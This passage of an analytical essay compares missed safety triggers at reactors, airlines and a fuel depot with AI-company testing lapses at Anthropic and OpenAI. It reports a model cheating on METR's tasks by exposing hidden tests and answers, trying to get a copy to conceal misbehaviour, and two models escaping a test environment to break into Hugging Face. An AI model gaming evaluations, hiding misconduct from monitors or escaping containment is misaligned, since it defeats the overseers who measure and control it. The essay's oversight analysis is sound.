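The growth factor can still help in setting the safety buffer that Karnofsky proposed. Suppose a company wanted stronger safeguards before its models reached a time horizon of 40 hours, and tested every six months. If the time horizon doubled every four months, the company would have to act when it reached about 14 hours to be safe until the next test. If it doubled every 89 days, the company would have to act at just under 10 hours. A company that wants a smaller buffer has to test more often.

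### Anthropic's old and new schedules

Anthropic used to have a testing schedule that took growth into account. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if automated tests in risky areas showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. It also met the standard if six months' worth of further training and better ways of using the model had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second condition because it had no way to measure such improvements. A designated officer could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

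An advantage of basing the trigger on growth is that tests come sooner when progress speeds up. Anthropic's illustration of a doubled pace of progress starts from a baseline in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If progress doubled to 81-fold a year, the fourfold increase would take less than four months, and a company that only tested every six months would test too late.

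In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed its three-month testing interval by three days. The reactor rules allow a 25 percent extension, or about 23 days on that interval, so a nuclear plant with the same delay would not have broken its rule. A grace period of a week or two would have covered the delay, but Anthropic doubled the interval to six months, which raises the average time a trigger goes undetected from six weeks to three months.

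Anthropic's reason was that extra time, apparently only three days, had let its teams draw out the model's abilities better. That is weak support for adding three months, though the argument is good in principle, because how thorough a test is can matter more than how often it is run. Anthropic also admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A test without these may miss an ability that users later find, however often the company repeats it.

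In the same review, Anthropic conceded that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer in scaling that the earlier policy had referred to. It could not predict with confidence how a model's abilities would change over such a range, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged that all these shortfalls posed minimal risk, which was probably right for the models of 2024.

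Since February 2026, Anthropic's schedule has applied mainly to reports. According to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 of the policy commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and any internal models that Anthropic determines could pose significant further risks. Version 3.4 still requires Risk Reports, but in it Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outsiders can check whether a report appeared on time, but it is much harder for them to tell whether Anthropic ran the right test on time, because the policy does not name one.

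The March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of twelve companies' policies stated when or how often the developer would run evaluations. The exceptions were the policies of Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA.

### One test, three results

A company can test on time and still not know whether the trigger has occurred, because the result may depend on how evaluators score the test. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

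METR detected more cheating than in any other public model that it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would run on its answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

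| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

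The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress if the doubling time is four months, and more than a year if it is 89 days. The choice of scoring rule therefore changed the result more than a six-month delay in testing would have. The model would have been below a 40-hour threshold under METR's standard method and above it under the other two.

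METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The conclusion seems plausible, but the trend is weak evidence here because a tripwire is most useful when a model jumps ahead of the trend, and assuming that the trend continues can't reveal such a jump.

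Unlike a pump, an AI model may also recognise a test and hide misbehaviour. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning substantially about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared such incidents, but said it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence about a model that can recognise a test than about a pump, and repeating the test does not help if the model recognises it every time.

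### When a test can no longer rule the danger out

A test is saturated when models succeed at nearly everything in it. It can then show only the minimum level of a model's ability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figures of 71 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol are mostly extrapolation. Running a saturated test more often does not help, because a model just above the top of the scale gets the same result as one far beyond it.

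Anthropic's thresholds for automated research became harder to test for as models improved. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy included an easier checkpoint, which was whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that could not do them was clearly below the thresholds, so Anthropic needed no further test. Once models could do them, the company had to assess the real threshold, which was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

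One solution is to treat doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold as a trigger. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, by installing the stronger safeguards and checking whether the model needed even stricter ones. OpenAI used the same principle when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. The rule removes an incentive to test badly, because a company with a weak or saturated test cannot claim that its model is safe just because it lacks evidence of danger.

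The disadvantage is false alarms. Safeguards on a model that turns out to be harmless cost money and may block legitimate work, such as that of biologists. If the required action is a long pause, a company will also be under pressure to decide that it can rule out the danger. The principle is simplest to follow when the action is easy enough to take on suspicion alone. Anthropic, for example, published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, although it maintained that the model had not crossed the threshold. The report was close to one of the actions that crossing the threshold would have required, a written case that the company had identified and mitigated the risks from a model with goals of its own.

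In version 3.4, Anthropic treats the automated-research threshold as met only once it determines that the criteria apply. In the earlier version, uncertainty was enough to bring the safeguards into force. If Anthropic is uncertain now, it must still discuss the risk in its reports.

A "cannot rule out" trigger also needs to state how much doubt is acceptable, since no test can exclude a capability completely. The reactor specifications do this for fuel overheating with a standard of 95 percent probability at 95 percent confidence. An AI company could similarly treat a threshold as crossed unless the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is below it. With a threshold of 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would not have set off the trigger under METR's standard method, which gives an interval ending at 40 hours. It would have done so if METR had discarded the cheating attempts, because that interval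 ends at 11,400 hours. The company would therefore have to write the scoring rule into the condition before seeing any results.

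## How triggers went unnoticed in nuclear power, aviation and fuel storage

US reactor operators must report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when they discover that a plant has run in a state its technical specifications prohibit. For example, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, filed *Licensee Event Report 50-260/2010-001-00* (2010) after both loops of an emergency cooling system at its Browns Ferry Unit 2 became inoperable. A count of such reports would show roughly how often plants break their conditions, but the NRC's yearly reviews of event reports do not count them separately.

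### How often it happens

US nuclear plant operators filed 165 event reports in 2024, up from 138 in 2023, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) and its previous edition (Hunter, 2024). The US has a little over 90 power reactors, so each files fewer than two reports a year on average. The reports cover both hidden faults and sudden events, such as automatic shutdowns.

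NRC analysts search the reports for events that made damage to a reactor core noticeably more likely. For a lasting fault, the threshold is an increase of one in a million in the probability of core damage. Hunter lists ten events for 2024 that passed the NRC's thresholds, two of them with only a preliminary assessment. Two of the ten were sudden, and the other eight were faults that had lasted for months:

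| Reactor | What failed | Exposure time |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 2 | High-pressure emergency cooling | 92 days |
| North Anna 2 | Diesel generator | 93 days |
| Waterford | Diesel generator | 94 days |
| Susquehanna 1 | Diesel generator | 96 days |
| Susquehanna 2 | Same diesel generator | 96 days |
| FitzPatrick | Diesel generator | 195 days |
| Catawba 2 | Ventilation of a diesel generator room | 274 days |
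| South Texas 1 | Pressure relief valve | 1 year |

The exposure time is the period for which the analysts count the equipment as unavailable. It can include repairs, so it only roughly equals the time the fault went undetected. The median exposure time is 96 days. Under the template specifications, an operator who finds a broken diesel generator has 72 hours to repair it. The shortest generator fault in the table lasted about 30 times as long.

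The table overstates how long a typical fault lasts, because longer faults add more risk and so are more likely to pass the threshold. The analysts set aside 141 reports at the start, many of which presumably concern shorter or less important faults. They ruled out others after a closer look. At Watts Bar 2, for instance, an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled one cooling train while the other was out for maintenance, but reopened the valve four minutes later. At the Cooper plant, workers overtightened a nut when they replaced a pump in July 2022. Operators discovered the fault 29 days later, when a bearing overheated after the pump had run for about six hours, so a one-hour trial run might well have missed it.

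These figures count only the lapses that somebody found. If a pump fails after one test and a mechanic happens to replace the broken part before the next, nobody learns that the plant was outside its limit. A fault that no test can reveal stays out of the statistics until an overhaul or an accident exposes it. A low number of reports can therefore mean either that the plants are in good order or that their tests are weak.

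Even a known fault may be missing from the count. The Waterford generator is in the table only because of an NRC inspection finding, as the operator issued no event report for it. The count can also be too high. At Dresden 2, a monthly check found air in an emergency cooling pipe and the operator reported the system inoperable. A contractor later calculated that the system would have worked anyway, and the operator withdrew the report.

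Aviation has a published compliance rate, but the rate has the same weakness. In 2008 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that an audit had found 99 percent compliance with its airworthiness directives, which are mandatory orders to inspect or repair aircraft. Defense Daily's *Public Airing of Southwest Maintenance Lapses* adds that four airlines were still under investigation and that three of them had missed inspection deadlines. In the first phase of the audit, inspectors checked only ten directives at each airline.

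The rate of undetected lapses is therefore unknown. But investigators have reconstructed some lapses in detail, showing how a trigger can go unnoticed for months or years.

### Davis-Besse: a leak below the limit

The cooling water in a pressurised water reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. The control rods enter the reactor vessel through nozzles in its steel lid, called the head. If a nozzle cracks, water can seep out and boil away, leaving acid that corrodes the head.

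The technical specifications at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio run by FirstEnergy, forbade any leakage through the wall of the coolant system. They allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, because seals and valves always lose a little water and staff cannot trace all of it. Staff calculated the leak rate from the amount of water the system lost, which did not show where the water went. A cracked nozzle can leak far less than a gallon a minute, so the measured rate stayed below its limit for years while water escaped through the reactor vessel head, where no leakage was allowed.

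In 1993, the nuclear industry concluded that severe corrosion of a vessel head was unlikely because plants would detect a leaking nozzle first. The NRC agreed, according to its brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. But the leak-rate limit was too coarse to ensure this, so detection depended largely on people looking at the head and understanding what they saw. A report by the audit office of the US Congress (GAO, 2004) includes a photograph of rust and boric acid on the Davis-Besse head. The NRC's resident inspector had been able to see this evidence during the 2000 refuelling outage.

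In late 2001, NRC staff were worried about cracked nozzles and prepared an order to shut the plant down for inspection at the end of the year. FirstEnergy replied that the plant could safely run until its scheduled refuelling at the end of March 2002. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, the NRC shelved the order and accepted a shutdown date of 16 February. That was roughly halfway between the other two dates, so it looks more like a bargain than the result of a safety analysis.

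The outage began on 16 February. *Cracked nozzles lead to corrosion*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that FirstEnergy found three cracked and leaking nozzles and told the NRC on 27 February. On 5 March, workers repairing the nozzles discovered a cavity in the head (NRC, 2002). The acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the reactor's pressure.

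Nobody recorded when the leak began. If the rust seen in 2000 came from the cracked nozzles, the leak went undetected for at least about two years. The agreed delay of less than seven weeks probably added little to damage that had taken years to develop. But when the NRC agreed to it, nobody knew how little steel remained, and the steel might have failed before the delay ended.

An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the NRC, the owner and the industry for not following up on experience at other plants. It also blamed the owner for giving safety problems too little attention and the NRC for not putting together the information it had. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary for the US Department of Energy, notes that only two such cases of corrosion had occurred before, both in 1987. That partly explains why people misinterpreted the deposits.

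The task force also recommended that the NRC set action levels for unidentified leakage and look for adverse trends in it. The one-gallon limit does not distinguish between readings below it. If a plant's leakage doubles after years of holding steady, something has probably changed, even if it is still well within the limit.

### Browns Ferry: a valve that only looked open

Browns Ferry Unit 1, in Alabama, has an emergency system that pumps water into the reactor at low pressure after a serious leak. The system has more than one loop, and the technical specifications limit how long the reactor may run without one of them.

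On 23 October 2010, while the unit was shut down for refuelling, operators tried to use one loop for ordinary cooling. The control-room lights showed that its injection valve was open, but no water flowed, according to an event report in the NRC's files. Nuclear Street's *NRC Orders Inspection at Browns Ferry after Valve Malfunction* (2011) reported that the valve had last worked in March 2009.

The valve failed at some point in those 19 months or so, so the failure could have gone undetected for anywhere from a few days to about 19 months. If every failure date is equally likely, the average is between nine and ten months. For much of that period, the operators would have relied on a loop that could not deliver water.

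*US Nuclear Plant Cited for Safety* reports that NRC officials criticised TVA for not finding the fault sooner through routine inspections and tests. The lights evidently tracked the mechanism that moves the valve, not the flow of water, so the valve would have passed even if staff had operated it every day and watched the lights. To find the fault, they needed to send water through the valve or examine its inside. Sending water through it is hard while the plant is running, because a low-pressure pump cannot push water into a reactor at full operating pressure. The most realistic test therefore has to wait for a shutdown, which may be more than a year away.

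TVA's event report also served as a formal notice of a component defect. In its final decision, the NRC (2011) blamed TVA's inadequate design control and maintenance. Both explanations may be right, since a defective part could have caused the valve to break and poor maintenance could have let the break go unnoticed. The NRC classed the finding as "red", the highest of its four levels of safety significance, although the accidents in which the fault could have led to core damage were very unlikely. TVA repaired the valve before restarting the reactor.

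### Southwest Airlines: inspections that nobody scheduled

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s for cracks. Under directive 2004-18-06, certain models need an inspection every 4,500 flights once they have made 35,000. If an airline finds that it has missed an inspection, it must ground the aircraft immediately.

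Southwest missed this inspection on 46 aircraft. *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (Scovel, 2008), testimony to Congress by the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, gives the dates for each. The earliest missed inspection was due on 17 June 2006, and Southwest discovered the problem on 14 March 2007, so the longest undetected period was almost nine months. The 46 aircraft made 61,224 flights while overdue, carrying an estimated 6 million passengers. The FAA's figures, reported in Business Travel News Europe's *FAA proposes Southwest fine*, add up to 18 more flights than that.

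On average, the aircraft were inspected 1,331 flights late. The longest delay was 1,878 flights, or 42 percent of the inspection interval. Even with the 25 percent extension that reactor operators are allowed for their tests, 35 of the 46 aircraft would have been overdue.

According to AIN (2008), Southwest said that it had performed the inspection but missed 0.6 percent of the area, and that this was "never a safety of flight issue". It had also helped to develop the inspection programme in 1999, before the FAA made it mandatory. The small percentage is not very reassuring, because crack inspections target places where cracks are likely and a single crack can be dangerous. When Southwest finally inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five by Scovel's count and six by the FAA's. The longest crack that Scovel lists measured four inches, on an aircraft whose inspection was only about four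 months overdue.

The inspector general concluded that Southwest lacked an adequate system to ensure it completed such inspections. The airline blamed "individual human error", promised to add an employee to the group that handles directives, and told the existing staff to review the documents properly. This response suggests that someone had left part of the directive out of the maintenance schedule. If so, mechanics could have done everything on the schedule and still missed the inspection, which would not have appeared on a list of overdue work.

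Southwest told the FAA about the lapse on 15 March but kept flying the aircraft until 23 March, making 1,451 flights in those nine days. The FAA inspector who supervised the airline's maintenance had given permission, which he had no authority to do. He later admitted that he should have grounded the aircraft, but said he had expected this to harm the FAA politically.

On 19 March, Southwest formally stated that it was in compliance, meaning that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft. According to Scovel's table, Southwest inspected 12 of the 46 aircraft after that day. On 22 March, another FAA inspector saw a mechanic repairing a crack on one of the reported aircraft, which had flown the day before. Southwest had inspected the other 34 within five days of the discovery, so grounding all 46 would probably have disrupted its flights for only about a week. Several of the aircraft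 also landed repeatedly at airports where mechanics could have inspected them.

One Southwest aircraft flew for 27 months after missing a different crack inspection in October 2004. The airline found out in January 2007, when maintenance staff noticed six cracks in the fuselage and a repair station looked into the records. In early 2008 Southwest found four more aircraft that had missed the inspection under directive 2004-18-06. It discovered the last of these, which had made 889 flights while overdue, only because the inspector general had asked it to check its earlier figures. Either the original count of 46 was too low or the problem had continued, or both. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million and settled for $7.5 million, according to ProPublica's *Southwest Airlines Incident Highlights Cracks in Federal Oversight*.

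### Buncefield: a stuck gauge and a disabled switch

The Buncefield depot, north of London, stored petrol and aviation fuel. UK law required its operator to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident. The main source on what went wrong is *Buncefield*, a report by the UK's safety and environment regulators, acting together as the Competent Authority.

Two devices protected Tank 912 from overfilling. A gauge showed the fuel level in the control room and set off three alarms as the level rose. If the fuel rose past the highest of these alarms, an independent switch was supposed to sound another alarm and close the incoming pipelines automatically.

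A delivery of petrol began at 18:50 on Saturday 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, so the level on the screen stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. The supervisors relied on the alarms to know when to act, but the alarms depended on the same gauge and did not sound. The switch did not work either. At 05:37 petrol began to spill from the roof, and by the time the vapour exploded, just after 06:01, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the nearby industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days.

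The gauge had already stuck 14 times since 31 August, when the tank returned to service after maintenance, or about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again. At other times they called the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, which never found the cause. Nobody entered the failures properly in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were. After each quick repair the gauge appeared to work again, so nobody saw the pattern.

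The switch had a more unusual problem. It had a lever for testing, with three positions:

- **Horizontal:** the switch was ready to detect a full tank.
- **Raised:** the switch set off the alarm as if the tank were full, so staff could test the alarm circuit.
- **Lowered:** the switch was disabled. This position served for tests only when a customer used the switch to detect a low fuel level, which Tank 912 did not need.

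A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal after each test. The supplier, TAV Engineering, never explained the padlock's importance, and Motherwell's staff apparently thought it was there to prevent tampering. They installed the switch without it. After a test, the lever could stay in the lowered position or fall into it, and the switch would then do nothing.

The test therefore created the fault it was supposed to detect. The alarm sounded while staff held the lever up, but the switch could fail as soon as they let go. Motherwell had installed the switch on 1 July 2004, so the fault went undetected for at most about 17 months. The switch may have worked for some of that time, depending on where the lever came to rest. More frequent testing would not have helped, and might have made failure more likely by giving the lever more chances to rest in the wrong position.

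Depot staff had also known by the first week of April 2004 that the previous switch on Tank 912 was broken, but they kept using the tank for almost three months until the new switch arrived. Another busy petrol tank had run without a switch for at least nine months. Under a rule like those for reactors, the operator would have had to stop filling Tank 912 unless it repaired the switch within a fixed time.

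Supervisors had reasons for carrying on. The depot handled four times as much fuel as in its early years, and people elsewhere controlled two of its three pipelines. They worked 12-hour shifts, and with overtime some worked up to 84 hours in a week. One supervisor had asked for a backup switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. The judge in the criminal case attributed the failings mainly to slackness, inefficiency and complacency rather than cost-cutting. Courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. TAV later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping below the horizontal.

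### Five causes of a missed trigger

The four cases support five causes, though several were at work in more than one case.

| Cause | Evidence | What could have revealed or stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy stays quiet | Davis-Besse: the total leak rate was within its limit while a nozzle leaked | Inspecting the nozzles, and investigating small rises in the leak rate |
| A test misses the function | Browns Ferry: the lights showed an open valve without any flow. Buncefield: the test did not show whether the switch worked afterwards | Sending water through the valve, and checking the lever after each test |
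| A duty is missing from the tracking list | Southwest: the airline had no adequate system for tracking the required inspections | Comparing the schedule with the directive line by line |
| A sensor is dead | Buncefield: the gauge showed a constant level in a filling tank | An alarm for a reading that does not change when it should |
| People tolerate a known lapse | Southwest: 1,451 flights after the discovery. Buncefield: a tank in use with a broken switch | A fixed deadline, and someone with the power and duty to enforce it |

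The third cause also occurs on a much smaller scale. In 2019, four fuel elements at Kansas State University's research reactor were not inspected within the required interval because of a tracking error, according to a list kept by TRTR, an organisation of research reactors.

Davis-Besse only partly fits the last cause. When the NRC agreed to delay the inspection, its staff suspected but did not know that the nozzles were leaking. Under a rule that treats such doubt as a trigger, the plant would have had to shut down unless it could prove that its nozzles were sound, and the NRC would have had less room to negotiate the inspection date.

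Running the existing tests more often would not have helped in any of the four cases. In three of them the routine checks could not reveal the fault, and at Southwest the inspection was apparently not on the schedule.

People also misread the absence of a warning. A low leak rate, a short list of overdue inspections or a silent alarm can mean either that everything is fine or that the check does not work. One can find out which by creating a situation in which a working device must respond. Similarly, later versions of the Buncefield gauge could raise an alarm when fuel was flowing into a tank but the measured level did not change. A blocking classifier that has stopped nothing for a week may have had nothing to stop or may be switched off, which is a good reason to test it with forbidden requests.

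Having two safeguards can encourage people to tolerate a fault in either one. At Buncefield, a supervisor could tolerate a sticking gauge because there was also a switch, and a manager could tolerate a broken switch because supervisors watched the gauge. Each judgement might have been reasonable if the other device had been reliable. Nobody assessed the two together, so the depot effectively had no dependable protection.

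Four serious cases cannot show how common each cause is. Investigators examined them thoroughly because the damage or danger was great, whereas a missed inspection with no consequences rarely gets a public inquiry. The NRC's broader record gives some indication. Hunter looked at faults from 2015 to 2024 that significantly affected risk and that inspectors linked to an operator's poor performance. The most likely reasons Hunter found were inadequate procedures and ineffective corrective action programmes, which are plants' systems for recording and fixing known problems. This suggests that people often miss a serious fault after failing to deal properly with a problem they already knew about, as happened with the gauge at Buncefield.

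## Missed and disputed triggers at AI companies

The AI industry has no large collection of event reports like the NRC's. Outsiders learn about lapses mainly from what the companies publish and from watchdog groups that compare it with the companies' promises. Four cases from 2026 are detailed enough to compare with those from reactors, airlines and fuel depots. In two, Anthropic found that a safeguard had been missing for months. In the other two, OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether the company followed its own policies.

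### Eleven months without classifiers

AI companies pay people to talk to their models and judge the answers, then use those judgements in training. At Anthropic, many of these people work for outside vendors. The company first released models with classifiers to block biological weapons content in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms until April 2026. In that time, roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic disclosed this in its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, and The Next Web reported the details in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

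The cause was a flag, a label on a request that tells the software how to handle it. Anthropic intended this flag only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". If it had turned off only the blocking, staff reviewing the logs might have noticed conversations that the classifier should have stopped.

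Anthropic relied on the vendors to vet these workers, but many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with only basic technical training. The vast majority of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic concedes that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example as a red-teamer, who tries to provoke harmful answers so that the company can prevent them.

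The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could search the whole period afterwards. It had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message from a person for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations with both legitimate and potentially harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

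This is probably right, if only because very few people want to build such weapons. The argument from short conversations is weaker. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that someone may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single exchange could solve. The red-teaming sample is also small. If 30 random transcripts out of 378 are clean, as many as 34 of the 378 could still be concerning at 95 percent confidence. Anthropic itself described an attacker getting a red-teaming job. That attacker's transcripts would be in this group, where asking for weapons is part of the work. The review also could only find what Sonnet 5 flagged.

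In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a smaller lapse on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking by biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so almost all of the exposure came from slow detection.

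Anthropic concluded from the eleven-month gap that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If somebody claimed to have beaten the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route that had no classifiers. The August report describes at least one more lapse of this kind. Anthropic had misconfigured the filters meant to keep certain transcripts of misbehaving models out of its training data, and they did not work for several generations of models before anyone noticed.

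### What Anthropic had written in February

When Anthropic activated the classifiers in May 2025, it promised to monitor continually whether its safeguards were still sufficient. Nine months later it assessed them in its *Risk Report* (2026), the first under its rewritten policy. Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible".

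Anthropic's February report listed protections that included real-time classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and manual vetting of users exempt from them. At the time, some 50,000 people whom Anthropic had not vetted were exempt in practice. The company now admits that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

Much of the February analysis deals with universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get a user past a model's restrictions. That analysis assumes that the classifier is running. It was not running on the feedback platforms, so making it harder to fool would not have protected any conversations there. An outside review did not help either, because METR (2026) examined only the February report's section on automated research.

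In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, describes this as a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The change is to Anthropic's credit, since a company rarely corrects a safety verdict that nobody had challenged. But it is hard to tell how large the correction is because, as thezvi notes, the levels do not seem to have strict definitions. One step could mean a slightly higher risk or one several times higher.

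The closest match among the older cases is Southwest Airlines, which failed to keep track of a required inspection. Even if Anthropic had thoroughly tested its classifiers on every route it had thought of, the feedback platforms would still have had no classifiers. Like the test lever on the Buncefield switch, the flag had a proper use but could leave a safeguard disabled without any warning.

The comparison with Southwest has two limits. Routes to a model are harder to keep track of than an airline's aircraft, because an engineer can open a new one by changing a setting. Anthropic was also better able to reconstruct what had happened, since a company with complete transcripts can search every exchange that took place without a classifier, whereas nobody can find out what day the valve at Browns Ferry broke. However, the transcripts record only what people asked and what the model answered.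 Southwest could see and repair the cracks when it finally inspected its aircraft, but Anthropic cannot see what a contractor did with an answer or take the answer back.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI has two policies on dangerous capabilities. The *Preparedness Framework* contains the High and Critical thresholds. The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from May 2026, and OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

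The newer framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In three of them OpenAI defines tiers from 1 to 3. For loss of control, the tiers are roughly as follows:

- **Tier 1:** the model reliably completes complex tasks with several steps, but falls short of human experts. It deceives people only in narrow situations where someone has strongly prompted it to.
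- **Tier 2:** the model does long and complex tasks about as well as an expert, and can reliably avoid detection, even when a monitor reads its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** the model does most complex projects better than the best experts and works alone for long periods. Monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation because it believes monitoring after release may work better than testing before release.

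The Midas Project, which had accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, found no tiers in OpenAI's safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The group claims that OpenAI therefore departed from its own framework, and so broke SB 53, at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

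OpenAI promised less than the accusation suggests. According to Forlini, the company committed to assigning every new model a tier in each of the four categories, with different mitigations for each tier. But in the framework, OpenAI commits to using tiers to estimate risks only "where appropriate and practicable", and to matching its mitigations to a model's capability, without listing them tier by tier. Before accepting a risk, it is supposed to review the tiers and document why the risk is acceptable. OpenAI does not promise to publish the tiers in the chapter on risk assessment, so a duty to do so would have to come from the separate chapter on model reporting or from the law.

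OpenAI's reply is still unsatisfying because it leaves unclear whether anyone assigned the tiers. If OpenAI did assign them, it could end most of the dispute by publishing a few numbers. Otherwise, it would have to argue that tiers were neither appropriate nor practicable for three major releases in a row, only months after it defined them.

The omission matters most for loss of control. In cyber offence, outsiders can work out the answer because tier 3 closely resembles the Critical threshold and OpenAI has rated Astra as Critical. They cannot do the same for loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess it, although the framework does have thresholds for AI self-improvement, which is one part of the category. Astra appeared less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, so readers of Astra's safety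 report would especially have wanted to know how well it could evade human control.

The closest parallel in the older industries is again a duty missing from the tracking list. If nobody had added the tiers to OpenAI's release checklist, that would easily explain why three releases did not mention them. But OpenAI may have decided not to publish the tiers, in which case the comparison fails, because Southwest had overlooked its inspection. An aviation inspector could also examine the aircraft and its records, while someone reading OpenAI's safety reports cannot tell whether an assessment was never done or was done but not published.

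### Whether a model was "Critical" in July

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The two were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it was testing the models' cyber abilities with reduced safeguards and had not told them to target Hugging Face.

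Several safety experts argued that at least one of the models had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, sets out the dispute. A model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them
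- devise and carry out an entirely new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal

If OpenAI labels a model Critical, its policy is to "halt further development" of that model until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition would include the models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argued that OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if the incident did not cross it. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after finishing a review with outside advisers.

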